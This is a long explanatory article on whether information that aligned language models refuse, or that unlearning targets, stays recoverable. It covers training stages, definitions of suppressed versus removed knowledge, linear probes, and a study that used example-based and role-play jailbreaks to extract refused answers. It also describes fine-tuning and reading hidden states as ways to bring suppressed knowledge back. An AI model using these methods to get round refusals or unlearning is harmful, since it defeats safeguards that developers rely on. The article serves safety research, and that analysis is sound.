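# Suppressed Knowledge in Aligned Language Models: Why Refused or Unlearned Information May Remain Recoverable

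## How a language model learns facts and learns to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Companies train chat assistants built on these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A refusal shows how the model behaves but is weak evidence of what information it contains. The answer may be suppressed rather than removed, and a different prompt, a change to the model's internal workings or a little further training may bring it out again. How often this happens and how long suppression lasts matter to anyone who relies on refusals to keep dangerous information out of reach. They matter equally for unlearning, which is training meant to delete chosen information from a finished model.

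The problem arises from the order in which developers train these models. A model learns most of its facts during a long first stage of training and learns to refuse later, from far less data.

### Predicting the next token

The first stage is pretraining. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that this training drives down, the loss, as

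loss = − average of log p(next token | text so far)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after the first five words, the loss at that point is about 0.1. If it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the right tokens become a little more probable, and then it moves on to the next batch.

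A language model learns that Canberra is Australia's capital because the fact improves its predictions of atlases, news reports and quiz pages that mention Australia, not because anyone enters it directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, states in its model card that it uses public internet data to build the model's broad knowledge of the world. Test scores also suggest that a model has much of its knowledge before it is trained as a chat assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Before any chat training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The finished chat version scored 80.9 in a test format that let it reason before answering.

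Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

### From answering to refusing

Supervised fine-tuning turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a reply they want, and train on the pairs. The loss has the same form as before but now covers the reply given the prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way, is a typical case. It used 7,019 training pairs and computed the loss only on the model's replies.

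Suppose a developer wants an assistant that will not discuss Australian geography. The developer writes a few hundred questions on the subject, pairs each with the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," and trains the model on them. Before this training, a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns nearly all its probability to replies that name Canberra. Each training example raises the probability of the apology and lowers that of other replies, until the apology becomes the most likely reply and the model refuses.

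The loss in this example measures only the probability of the apology given the question. It has no term for the association between Australia and Canberra. Training could reach the same low loss whether it leaves that association intact and changes only the reply, or damages the association as well. A developer who looks only at the training curve cannot tell which happened.

Training a model only on refusals could also teach it to refuse everything, so developers mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how safety training affects models that use tools, paired 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals, used in rotation, and added 80 harmless instructions with normal responses.

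Preference training usually follows. Here each prompt comes with two replies, one marked as better, and the training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

loss = − log σ( β × [ log p(better)/p₀(better) − log p(worse)/p₀(worse) ] )

in which p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model in place. For the Australian example the better reply would be the apology and the worse one "Canberra". This differs from supervised fine-tuning in that the answer itself now appears in the loss, and training pushes against it directly. But it pushes against "Canberra" as a reply to that question, which is still some way from pushing against the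 fact.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) used this method on Gemma-4-12B-it, an open model from Google, in 15 runs that differed only in the random seed and the file of preferences. With this design, researchers can attribute a change in a model's refusal rate to the preferences. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

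The stages overlap more than this account suggests. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included some instruction data late in base training, and fine-tuning can teach new facts. Still, most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, and most of its refusal behavior comes from later training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) similarly says that pretraining supplies broad capabilities, while post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, largely determines when a model refuses.

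### How much data each stage uses

The two kinds of training differ greatly in scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining on 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. Olmo 3 used less, but the Allen Institute published the composition of its later training sets as well, so the proportions can be checked. The figures below are for its chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct. The safety column is the total of the three datasets that Ettinger and colleagues list under safety.

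| Stage | Data | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | – |
| Midtraining (higher-quality text and tasks) | 100 billion tokens | – |
| Long-document training | 50 or 100 billion tokens, by model size | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 |
| Preference training | 259,922 prompts | 26,671 |

If each of the 110,295 safety examples were a thousand tokens long, which is generous for a chat reply, they would total about 110 million tokens, or about one for every 53,000 tokens in pretraining. This count excludes the 86,000 to 90,000 safety prompts used to fine-tune the sister model from which Olmo 3 Instruct started. Even with those included, the safety data would be very small compared with the pretraining data.

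Not all of these examples are refusals. One of the three datasets comes from *WildGuard* (2024), whose training collection deliberately includes both harmful and harmless requests, and replies that comply as well as ones that refuse. The number of examples that teach Olmo to refuse is therefore smaller than the table's last column, but the difference can't be calculated from the totals.

Developers can add refusals to an existing model with even less data. Safety training for RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models Zong and colleagues studied, used about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them direct harmful questions.

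The gap between base training and post-training is smaller in computing time than in data volume. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training, and much of those 9 days went to repeated trial runs and to training on mathematics, code and reasoning. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap in data volume itself makes alignment easy to reverse, but that claim needs separate evidence.

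The Olmo scores partly support attributing refusal to a single training stage. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model had already reached 92.1 on the developers' combined safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, and it finished training at 89.5. The reasoning version, however, rose from 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 83.6 after a long run of reinforcement learning, even though the listed domains for that run were mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

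### Weights, layers and hidden states

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, and the model uses the same set of weights for every user's question. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token.

The weights are arranged in a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and each layer updates the list. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Unlike weights, hidden states exist only while the model runs, and they change with every prompt.

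Suppose a model with 32 layers is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" If each word and the question mark count as one token, and we ignore the formatting that a chat program adds, the question has seven tokens. The model therefore produces 7 × 32 = 224 hidden states, each typically a list of thousands of numbers. In the early layers, the state for "Australia" may carry little beyond the identity of the word. In later layers, it can carry information about the country. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's state into probabilities for the first token of its reply, which affect whether the reply is likely to begin with "Canberra" or "I'm sorry". Even if the model refuses, a researcher can still examine the states from earlier layers.

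Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's state separately. Zong and colleagues showed that refusals reside in weights by copying chosen weights from RealSafe, a safety-trained model, into a version of the same architecture without that safety training. For each of three test sets, they kept 30 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the other model answered. Copying RealSafe's MLP weights led the recipient to refuse 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 prompts, while copying the attention weights instead led it to refuse 5, 2 and 10.

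The transfer was imperfect. With a second pair of models, copying the MLP weights led to refusals on only 4 of 30 prompts in one test set. In the RealSafe case, the recipient also began to refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, so the copied weights caused some unwanted refusals as well as the intended ones.

### What a person can reach

Outside researchers cannot run an experiment of that kind on a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights and offers only an interface that takes in text and returns text. Open weights let anyone who downloads them read the model's hidden states, alter those states during a run, and train the model further. *Before Retrieval Begins* included three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, in its measurements of behaviour, but its analysis of internal mechanisms required open weights.

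The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out that most models called "open source" are released with their weights but without their training data, and that Olmo 3 is an exception. This matters in practice for studying suppression, because researchers can settle whether a model ever had the chance to learn a given fact only by checking its training data.

Someone who can use a model only through its interface can still change the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the weights, so any information in the reply that wasn't in the prompt must have come from the model or from a tool it can use, such as web search.

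### Refusals, filters and ignorance

Some refusals come from a separate program, which a company can place in front of the model to block certain requests or behind it to block certain replies. *WildGuard* is one such program, itself a language model trained for moderation. Its training data contains 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with responses, so it learns to judge both requests and replies. A user who sees a refusal may be unable to tell whether the model wrote it or a filter substituted it.

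A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model would answer as readily as before if the company switched the filter off. Published weights do not include the company's filter, and anyone who runs the model at home has one only if they install it. Refusal training does change the weights, so it is the only one of the two that could have affected the underlying knowledge.

A model may also fail to answer a question because it never learned the fact, which is different from refusing. Zong and colleagues count a reply as a refusal when the model explicitly rejects a request because it has recognised something harmful or unethical in it. Gaps in knowledge are common. The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model scored only 25.0 on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things, and there is no reason to think it was withholding the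 answers it missed.

A refusal and an admission of ignorance can sound identical. The automatic refusal detector in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am unable", which is a reasonable shortcut when every prompt is harmful, but the same patterns would match "I cannot recall the date". Training data can blur the distinction further. Olmo 3's tool-use examples include replies in which the assistant declines because it lacks the necessary information or tools. A model might also claim not to know something it could state correctly, or confidently give a wrong answer. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by the wording of the reply, so they need other evidence, such as how the same model answered before it learned to refuse.

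## What it means for knowledge to be suppressed, removed or absent

The wording of a reply cannot show whether a model is withholding a fact, never learned it or lost it through unlearning, so researchers compare the model with one that never had the information. The idea owes much to privacy law, since people in the European Union can ask a company to erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is difficult once a company has trained a model on those data. Nobody can find a single training example among the weights and delete it like a row in a database. The company could train a new model from scratch without the data, but for a large model this is often too expensive. Researchers therefore look for cheaper methods and judge them by how closely the result resembles the retrained model.

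### The retraining standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", set out the standard formally. Let D be the training data and F the part the model should forget. Training involves chance, so the same data produce a slightly different model on every run, and the comparison has to be between whole distributions of models. Unlearning is exact when

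distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Large language models rarely meet this condition. Most work uses an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. Researchers can measure that distance from the retrained model by comparing either weights or replies to a set of prompts.

A model's failure to answer questions about removed data doesn't show that it matches a model retrained without that data. Suppose a developer tries to remove a set of pages on Australian geography and then asks the model 100 questions about them. The retrained model would probably answer some correctly, from other pages or by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that the two models differ. If fewer correct answers count as better, a model that refuses everything gets the best score, as Yoon and colleagues point out.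 Even matching the retrained model's score wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can give wrong answers as often as the retrained model does while keeping the associations behind the correct ones. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and then altered the classifiers' internal states as they ran. For most of the methods, this recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information.

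The retraining standard is also limited because it concerns data, whereas people who worry about dangerous knowledge care about information. A vast number of web pages name Canberra as Australia's capital, so if a developer removes one atlas and retrains, the new model will still name the capital, and the removal will count as a success under the standard. Yoon and colleagues accept this, saying that a developer who wants the model not to give the answer, regardless of source, has a different goal. Bogen and colleagues add that retraining removes only what a developer can identify in the data. A model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him.

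### Methods sorted by aim

*SoK* (2025), a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", makes the most direct attempt to separate removal from suppression, classifying unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intend. Removal-intended methods change the weights, typically by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less probable. Suppression-intended methods are meant only to keep the information out of the model's replies, and can act on the prompt, the hidden states or the scores used to pick the next token. The survey treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because true removal often means modifying every weight, which scales badly and may damage the model's other abilities.

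This taxonomy classifies methods by what they are intended to do, which they may fail to achieve. Yoon and colleagues put gradient ascent under "output likelihood suppression" because it lowers the probability of certain outputs but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model resembles a retrained one. The same method therefore counts as removal in one classification and suppression in the other. We have to measure a given model to know whether the method removed knowledge or suppressed it.

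### A definition by recovery cost

The three definitions below use recovery effort, which is the number of examples or training steps, or the size of the internal change, needed to bring the information back. A researcher measures it in both the model under test and a control model, a comparable one that never learned the information.

- Suppressed knowledge is information that a model does not express under ordinary use but that someone can recover more cheaply than they could teach it to the control model.
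- Removed knowledge is information that a model once held and can now regain only at about the cost of learning it afresh.
- Absent knowledge is information that a model never learned, for example because the developer filtered it out of the training data.

Removed and absent knowledge cost about the same to restore. Only the model's history separates them.

Suppose a model refuses 500 questions on Australian geography, and a researcher fine-tunes it until it answers 90% of them correctly, which takes 100 steps. The control model, built the same way but without any Australian geography, needs 10,000 steps to reach 90%. The ratio is 100/10,000, or 0.01, so the knowledge was plainly suppressed.

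Suppose instead that the tested model had needed 4,000 steps, for a ratio of 0.4. The training may have damaged the stored facts but left some of them usable, or the tested model may simply learn new facts faster. The difference may also be due to chance. If repeated runs of the control range from 3,500 to 15,000 steps, then 4,000 is weak evidence of a real difference. If they range from 9,500 to 10,500, the tested model probably retained something, though needing 4,000 steps means it is not easy to reach. Because there is no natural cut-off between suppressed and removed, it is better to report the ratio than to force a label on it.

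In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games, molecules written as character strings, and web text. Some models, the controls, never received training on one skill, such as responding to check. Others learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the researchers withdrew its training signal. When training on the skill resumed, the chess models that had lost it needed between a twentieth and a fifth as many tokens as the controls, and the molecule models needed between about a tenth and a quarter. For grammatical agreement in web text, the ratio ranged from about 0.4 to 1.25, so in some comparisons the control needed fewer tokens. Neither unlearning nor withdrawing the training signal had reduced agreement to the control's level before retraining, which makes the web-text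 result hard to interpret as evidence either way.

The control has to match the tested model in everything except the information in question. In the same experiments, a chess model that had never trained on replies to check could learn them with less than 1% of the tokens that a blank model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5% counting the warm-up steps before the lessons. It had already learned how the pieces move. A researcher who used a blank model as the control would therefore have classified the skill as suppressed, even though the model had never trained on it.

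Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model for this purpose. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, including a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data, as long as the researcher states what the substitute leaves out. Researchers can also use models whose developers filtered the material out before training.

### Access and budget

How hard it is to recover knowledge from a model depends on what a person can change. Someone who can only write prompts may fail to extract an answer that someone with access to the weights could restore in minutes.

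*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) mainly distinguishes between concealment, where a prompt, a password or some other trigger brings the answer back, and erasure, where nothing short of changing the weights does. Two widely used unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, count as erasure on this test, although the paper accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. Under the definitions above, the same knowledge could be suppressed for a person who holds the weights. This is compatible with the paper's classification, which applies to people who cannot change the weights.

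*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, defines its categories partly by how much access an attacker has to the model. Behavioural suppression protects against people who can only send ordinary prompts. Weakening the internal representation makes recovery harder for people with partial access. True forgetting, which the survey equates with retraining from scratch, would protect against everyone, including people who have the weights. The survey considers this an open problem for large models.

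The amount of retraining also matters. In the invented example, 50 steps get nothing from either model and 20,000 are enough to teach even the control, so the suppressed knowledge makes a difference only between those amounts. Marosi and Antal saw something similar when they supplied only a tenth of the chess lessons. The models that had never had the skill reached the target level in 5 of 13 cases, and those that had lost it did so in 51 of 52, though 26 of these were already at the target when the lessons returned. When the researchers allowed only one upper block of the network or a small add-on to change, relearning took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens. A count of steps or tokens therefore means little unless the researcher also states which weights could change.

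### Hard cases

A model can sometimes infer an answer that was removed from its training data. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence stating that Canberra is Australia's capital but keeps those that place the parliament and the foreign embassies there. The model can still infer the answer, but the control model can do so with the same effort, so the ratio is near 1 and the knowledge is not suppressed. If the answer is dangerous, the fact that it is still available may matter more than whether it is suppressed. In a real example from chess, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

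To block deduction, a developer would also have to find the supporting material. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) defines the ideal set to forget as the original examples plus every other example whose absence would noticeably reduce recovery. Identifying that set exactly would require retraining the model once for each example, so in practice a developer can only approximate it.

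It can also be hard to tell whether a model deduced an answer or remembered it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) prevented four reasoning models from writing the names of 20 well-known algorithms and asked them to produce the algorithms. Their average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. This suggests the models had partly relied on the name to recall the method. But they didn't necessarily derive the algorithms they still produced, because a model might remember a procedure without its name.

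A prompt can supply the answer. If someone writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and then asks for the capital, a correct reply shows only that the model can read the prompt. Multiple-choice questions and strong hints cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The problem is less obvious when a researcher who knows the answer tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one that produces it, because the search may have encoded the answer in the prompt. Running the same prompt or search on the control model exposes all of these cases. If the control also answers "Canberra", the information came from the researcher.

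Linear probes raise a similar difficulty. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from a model's hidden states. If the examples pair Australia with Canberra, the probe can succeed by recognising "Australia" and returning the label it learned, using nothing from the model except the identity of the country. In a fairer test, researchers train the probe on other countries, try it on Australia, and repeat the procedure on a control. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is gone. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a tiny network in which they could follow every signal. After one kind of further training, a linear probe for a suppressed signal scored 0.508, where 0.5 is chance, while a more flexible probe on the same hidden states scored 0.718.

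Fine-tuning is the hardest case in practice, because it can always teach a model the facts anew. One remedy is to keep the target facts out of the fine-tuning data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) define their tests so that the fine-tuning data share no examples with the facts whose return they measure, and a retrained model given the same data should ideally not produce those facts. Marosi and Antal ran a comparison of this kind by continuing to train their chess models without training them on positions in check. They measured how much of the probability on legal escapes and king-unsafe moves went to the legal escapes. Within 12 steps, this share reached 81 to 91% in models that had unlearned how to escape check by gradient ascent. It changed by less than three percentage points in models that had never been trained on the skill. The training could not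 have taught the skill that quickly, because these control models would have learned it too.

When the training data must include the facts, a researcher can compare how quickly a model learns true facts and scrambled ones. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for national capitals from models with 7 billion parameters. They later taught one copy the real capitals and another a shuffled list, in which each country had some other country's capital. Late in training, the shuffled list took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the real one. For a blank model it took only 1.3 times as many, so the shuffled list is not much harder in itself, and the tested models had an advantage specific to the real capitals. But these models had never been trained to predict the capitals, and must have picked up part of the pattern from the rest of their data. A scrambled list can therefore rule out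 the possibility that a model just learns quickly, but only a control model can show that the tested model once held more knowledge than other data would have given it.

A researcher should also check that the model still gives different answers when the questions require them. A fine-tuned model that replies "Canberra" for Australia, New Zealand and Peru alike has not recovered any knowledge of their capitals. Samanta and colleagues found this failure in their small network, where one intervention increased the silenced output, but increased it most when the feature that output was supposed to detect was missing.

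### Two meanings of persistence

In papers on whether a safeguard "persists", the word may mean that the model keeps refusing or that the knowledge beneath the refusal survives. One can change without the other. In the chess models that unlearned by gradient ascent, the suppression ended within a dozen steps and the skill turned out to be largely intact. Knowledge can also fade while an output stays suppressed. Samanta and colleagues silenced one output of their network and then trained only the other outputs. The silenced output's weights did not change, but the internal signal behind it shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025 because it had been interfering with the outputs still in training. The information became harder to recover, with no visible change in the silenced output.

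For a developer, the best outcome is that the model keeps refusing long enough for the knowledge to fade. Neither experiments on a network with a four-number hidden state nor studies that report only refusal rates can show whether this happens in large language models.

### The argument for recoverability

The case for expecting refused knowledge to be recoverable has four premises.

1. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining.
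2. Alignment training changes how the model expresses those facts more than it changes how the model stores them.
3. A change smaller than teaching the facts afresh is enough to reach them.
4. Someone has the access needed to make that change.

If all four premises hold, someone can recover the refused information with less effort than it would take to teach it to the model. Any of the premises can fail. A developer might introduce a dangerous fact late in training, or refusal training might damage the model's knowledge of the facts it covers. Facts might also survive in a form that takes as much effort to recover as to learn. And a company might keep its weights private and block every prompt that works, so that the knowledge is suppressed but outsiders cannot recover it.

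Where a researcher has measured how much effort recovery takes against a good control, the measurement directly supports the claim about reachability. The premises about where the facts came from and what alignment training usually does add little in that case, but they give a reason to expect the same result for models and topics that nobody has tested.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

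The claim that alignment changes what a model expresses more than what it stores resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style of response to use with people. If refusal is such a style, training a model to refuse should leave its knowledge mostly intact.

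Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the supporting evidence into three kinds. Developers can turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant with very little data; Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples. Developers can also do it by training small add-on components, often less than 1% of the model's size. Sometimes a carefully written prompt is enough, with no change to the weights.

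Critics object that if the abilities were all present after pretraining, as the hypothesis claims, a little fine-tuning should bring performance close to its ceiling. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) point to many tasks on which performance keeps improving with much more training. A defender can reply that the ability was present but hard to bring out. Neither side can show that the other is wrong, because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are undefined.

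Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to repair this with a definition. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as

C(T at δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

and compare it with the length of the shortest program that reaches δ when it can also use the model's weights. The difference is the information the model holds about the task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers built the shortest programs they could, counting any data, weights or prompts inside them. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

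In their comparison of training stages, pretrained models could reach strong performance, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. This suggests that pretraining supplies the ability and post-training makes it much easier to use, which is a larger contribution than the word "superficial" implies. The results also leave open the possibility that refusal training does the opposite and makes some knowledge harder to reach.

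The measure works less well for facts. A list of 200 countries and their capitals, at 20 characters an entry, takes up about 4 kilobytes. A 151-kilobyte program could contain the whole list many times over, so it could score perfectly even with a model that knew no geography. For small sets of facts, a short program is therefore not evidence that knowledge was recovered from the model, and the comparison with a control model is still necessary.

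A small update to a model could also, in principle, destroy much of what it knows, just as a one-line command can erase a disk. Evidence that alignment takes little data or few weights therefore makes it plausible that the facts survive, but does not establish it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, where the aim is to bring out an ability rather than to train a model to withhold something it knows.

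## Reading refused answers from a model's internal states

If refusal training leaves a model's facts in place, its hidden states should contain some trace of them even when it refuses. Researchers usually look for this trace with a linear probe. Good probe scores are easy to overinterpret, so it helps to know how a probe works before looking at the findings.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry the population of each country. The researcher runs the model on one short sentence per country and saves the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer. With 200 countries and 3,000 numbers in each state, this gives a table A with 200 rows and 3,000 columns, and beside it a column y of 200 populations. The probe is a list w of 3,000 weights. It predicts a country's population by multiplying each number in that country's row by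 the matching weight and adding up the results. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, find the weights with

w = (AᵀA + λ·Id)⁻¹ Aᵀy

in which Id is the identity matrix and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large weights. The penalty matters because a table with more columns than rows lets a regression fit almost any labels exactly, even random ones.

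For the same reason, a good score on the countries used for fitting is not evidence that the probe works. The researcher has to hold some countries back, fit the probe on the rest, and compare its predictions for the held-back countries with the true figures. Each layer gets its own probe, and papers often report only the best layer's score. Choosing the best of a few dozen layers on the same held-back examples inflates that score a little.

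When the label is a choice between options rather than a number, the probe is a logistic regression, which outputs a probability for each option.

### How many bits a probe recovers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, score such probes by the information they recover:

I = H(T) − average of [ −log₂ p(correct answer) ]

H(T) is the uncertainty about the answer T before anyone looks at the hidden states, and p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer on held-out examples. With two equally common options, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns 50% to each option has a loss of 1 bit, so it recovers no information. A probe that always assigns 90% to the correct answer has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so it recovers about 0.85 bits.

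When a question has two equally likely options, the answer carries one bit of information. A probe that gives the right option 90% probability every time loses 0.15 bits and recovers 0.85. A probe that is always 90% confident but wrong one time in ten loses an average of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, and recovers only 0.53. In Liu and colleagues' own test, where the prompt told a model to withhold the answer to a two-option question, a linear probe recovered the full bit.

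*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure with the example of an intercepted message in code. The message contains the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Similarly, the amount of usable information in a hidden state depends on the method used to read it, so a probe's score is only a lower bound on what could be extracted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a linear probe may entirely miss information stored in a highly nonlinear form. A more powerful probe would miss less, but computation can also create usable information, as decryption does, so it becomes hard to tell whether the model or the probe worked out the answer. Linear probes are popular because they can do very little computation of their own.

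For numerical labels, papers usually report the correlation between predicted and actual values. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression their measure reduces to the share of variance explained, which is roughly the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 therefore corresponds to about 81% of the variance, 0.7 to about half, and 0.6 to just over a third.

### Refused questions about countries, jobs and people

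Shrivastava and Holtzman applied this method to questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as a country's average IQ or the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. They used three open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B and 01.AI's Yi-6B-Chat. To get labels, they used two kinds of jailbreak, one built from made-up examples and one from role-play, and took the number in each reply.

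To collect the hidden states, the researchers gave the model a separate prompt, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, job or person, and saved the last token's state at every layer. The prompt doesn't mention IQ or crime, so if a probe can predict the answer from these states, they contained the relevant information before anyone asked the question.

| Subject | Number | Example question | Probe results |
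|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 222 | Average IQ | Best on average; above 0.8 for IQ across the models |
| Occupations | 939 | Share with a criminal record | Around 0.7 for most questions in Gemma-2-9B, a few above 0.9; many around 0.6 in the smaller models |
| Political leaders | 2,282 | Share of statements that are lies | Much weaker |
| Invented names | 1,000 | Annual income | Much weaker |

The poor results for invented names are reassuring, because a person who doesn't exist has no income to know. A method that "recovered" one would be measuring something other than knowledge, perhaps stereotypes attached to the name. The poor results for political leaders are harder to explain, because these are real people with real heights and numbers of children. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the answers models give when their refusals are bypassed may vary too much for any probe to match,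 or that the models have no linear representation of these attributes. Small models may also know very little about most of the 2,282 leaders.

Only some of the information in the study was refused. The average refusal rate was 63%, but it ranged from 48% for Yi to 88% for the smaller Gemma, and it varied widely between questions. The larger Gemma refused every question about substance abuse in an occupation but none about annual income. It refused only 10% of the questions about the percentage of women in a job, one of the two attributes that Shrivastava and Holtzman use to illustrate their strongest results. For that attribute, the probe therefore mostly recovered information that the model would have given when asked.

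The researchers also trained probes on hidden states from the jailbreak prompts. With the example-based jailbreak, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With role-play, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. The researchers describe the improvement as surprisingly small and infer that jailbreaks bring out beliefs the model already had. That inference is reasonable for countries, where the neutral sentence already gave high scores. But a correlation can only rise by 0.9 if it started near zero, which means the hidden states for the neutral sentence held almost no linear trace of the answer the jailbreak later produced, so some jailbroken answers are probably generated on the spot.

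### From the base model to the chat model

A second experiment gives more direct evidence about what refusal training does. Each of the three models has a base version, without chat training, that answers these questions without a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on a base model's hidden states and answers, then applied them to the chat version's hidden states without retraining them. They compared the probes' predictions with the answers the chat model gave when jailbroken.

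On many questions, most clearly those about countries, the transplanted probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did badly for political leaders and invented names, mostly where the probes trained on the chat model also did badly. If chat training had erased the information or moved it elsewhere in the hidden states, the old weights would no longer have matched it, and the success for countries would be hard to explain. That success supports the premise that alignment changes how a model expresses what it learned more than how it stores it, at least for attributes like these in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

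The third experiment tried to show that the models use the information. For each attribute, the researchers sampled 15,000 pairs and asked which of the two had more of it, for example which of two occupations had the higher average IQ. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. It gives each item i a score s and assumes that

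P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / ( exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ) )

The ranking comes from the scores that best fit the observed choices. In Gemma-2-9B, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions for IQ and the percentage of women across occupations.

The models also refused to make the comparisons, so the researchers had to jailbreak them again with an adapted version of the example-based prompt. The role-play version got no answers. The experiment therefore compares two sets of jailbroken answers on the same subject, and their agreement is evidence that the answers are consistent. It doesn't show whether the information affects a model's behavior when its refusals haven't been bypassed. Such an effect would be worrying in the paper's own example, where a model giving career advice uses an occupation's supposed IQ without saying so.

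### What else the probe could be reading

A more basic difficulty is that the probe's labels are the answers the model gave when its refusals were bypassed, not facts, and many of these questions have no factual answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman say they endorse no true value for the average IQ of an occupation. The probe therefore predicts the number a model would give if pushed. That may be exactly what an auditor looking for hidden prejudice wants to know. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that refuses to give, say, a chemical procedure still holds the correct one, and the study tested only attributes with numerical answers.

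A probe may also detect something correlated with the answer rather than the answer itself. Suppose a model's bypassed answers about national IQ have a correlation of 0.85 with national income. A probe that reads only income from the hidden states will then also score 0.85, even if the model stores nothing about IQ. The model might even be guessing from income when it gives the bypassed answer. Two ways to test for this are to compare countries of similar income and to run the same procedure on a control model that never saw any material on IQ. Shrivastava and Holtzman report neither check. Without a control, their results show that the answers can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model is suppressing them.

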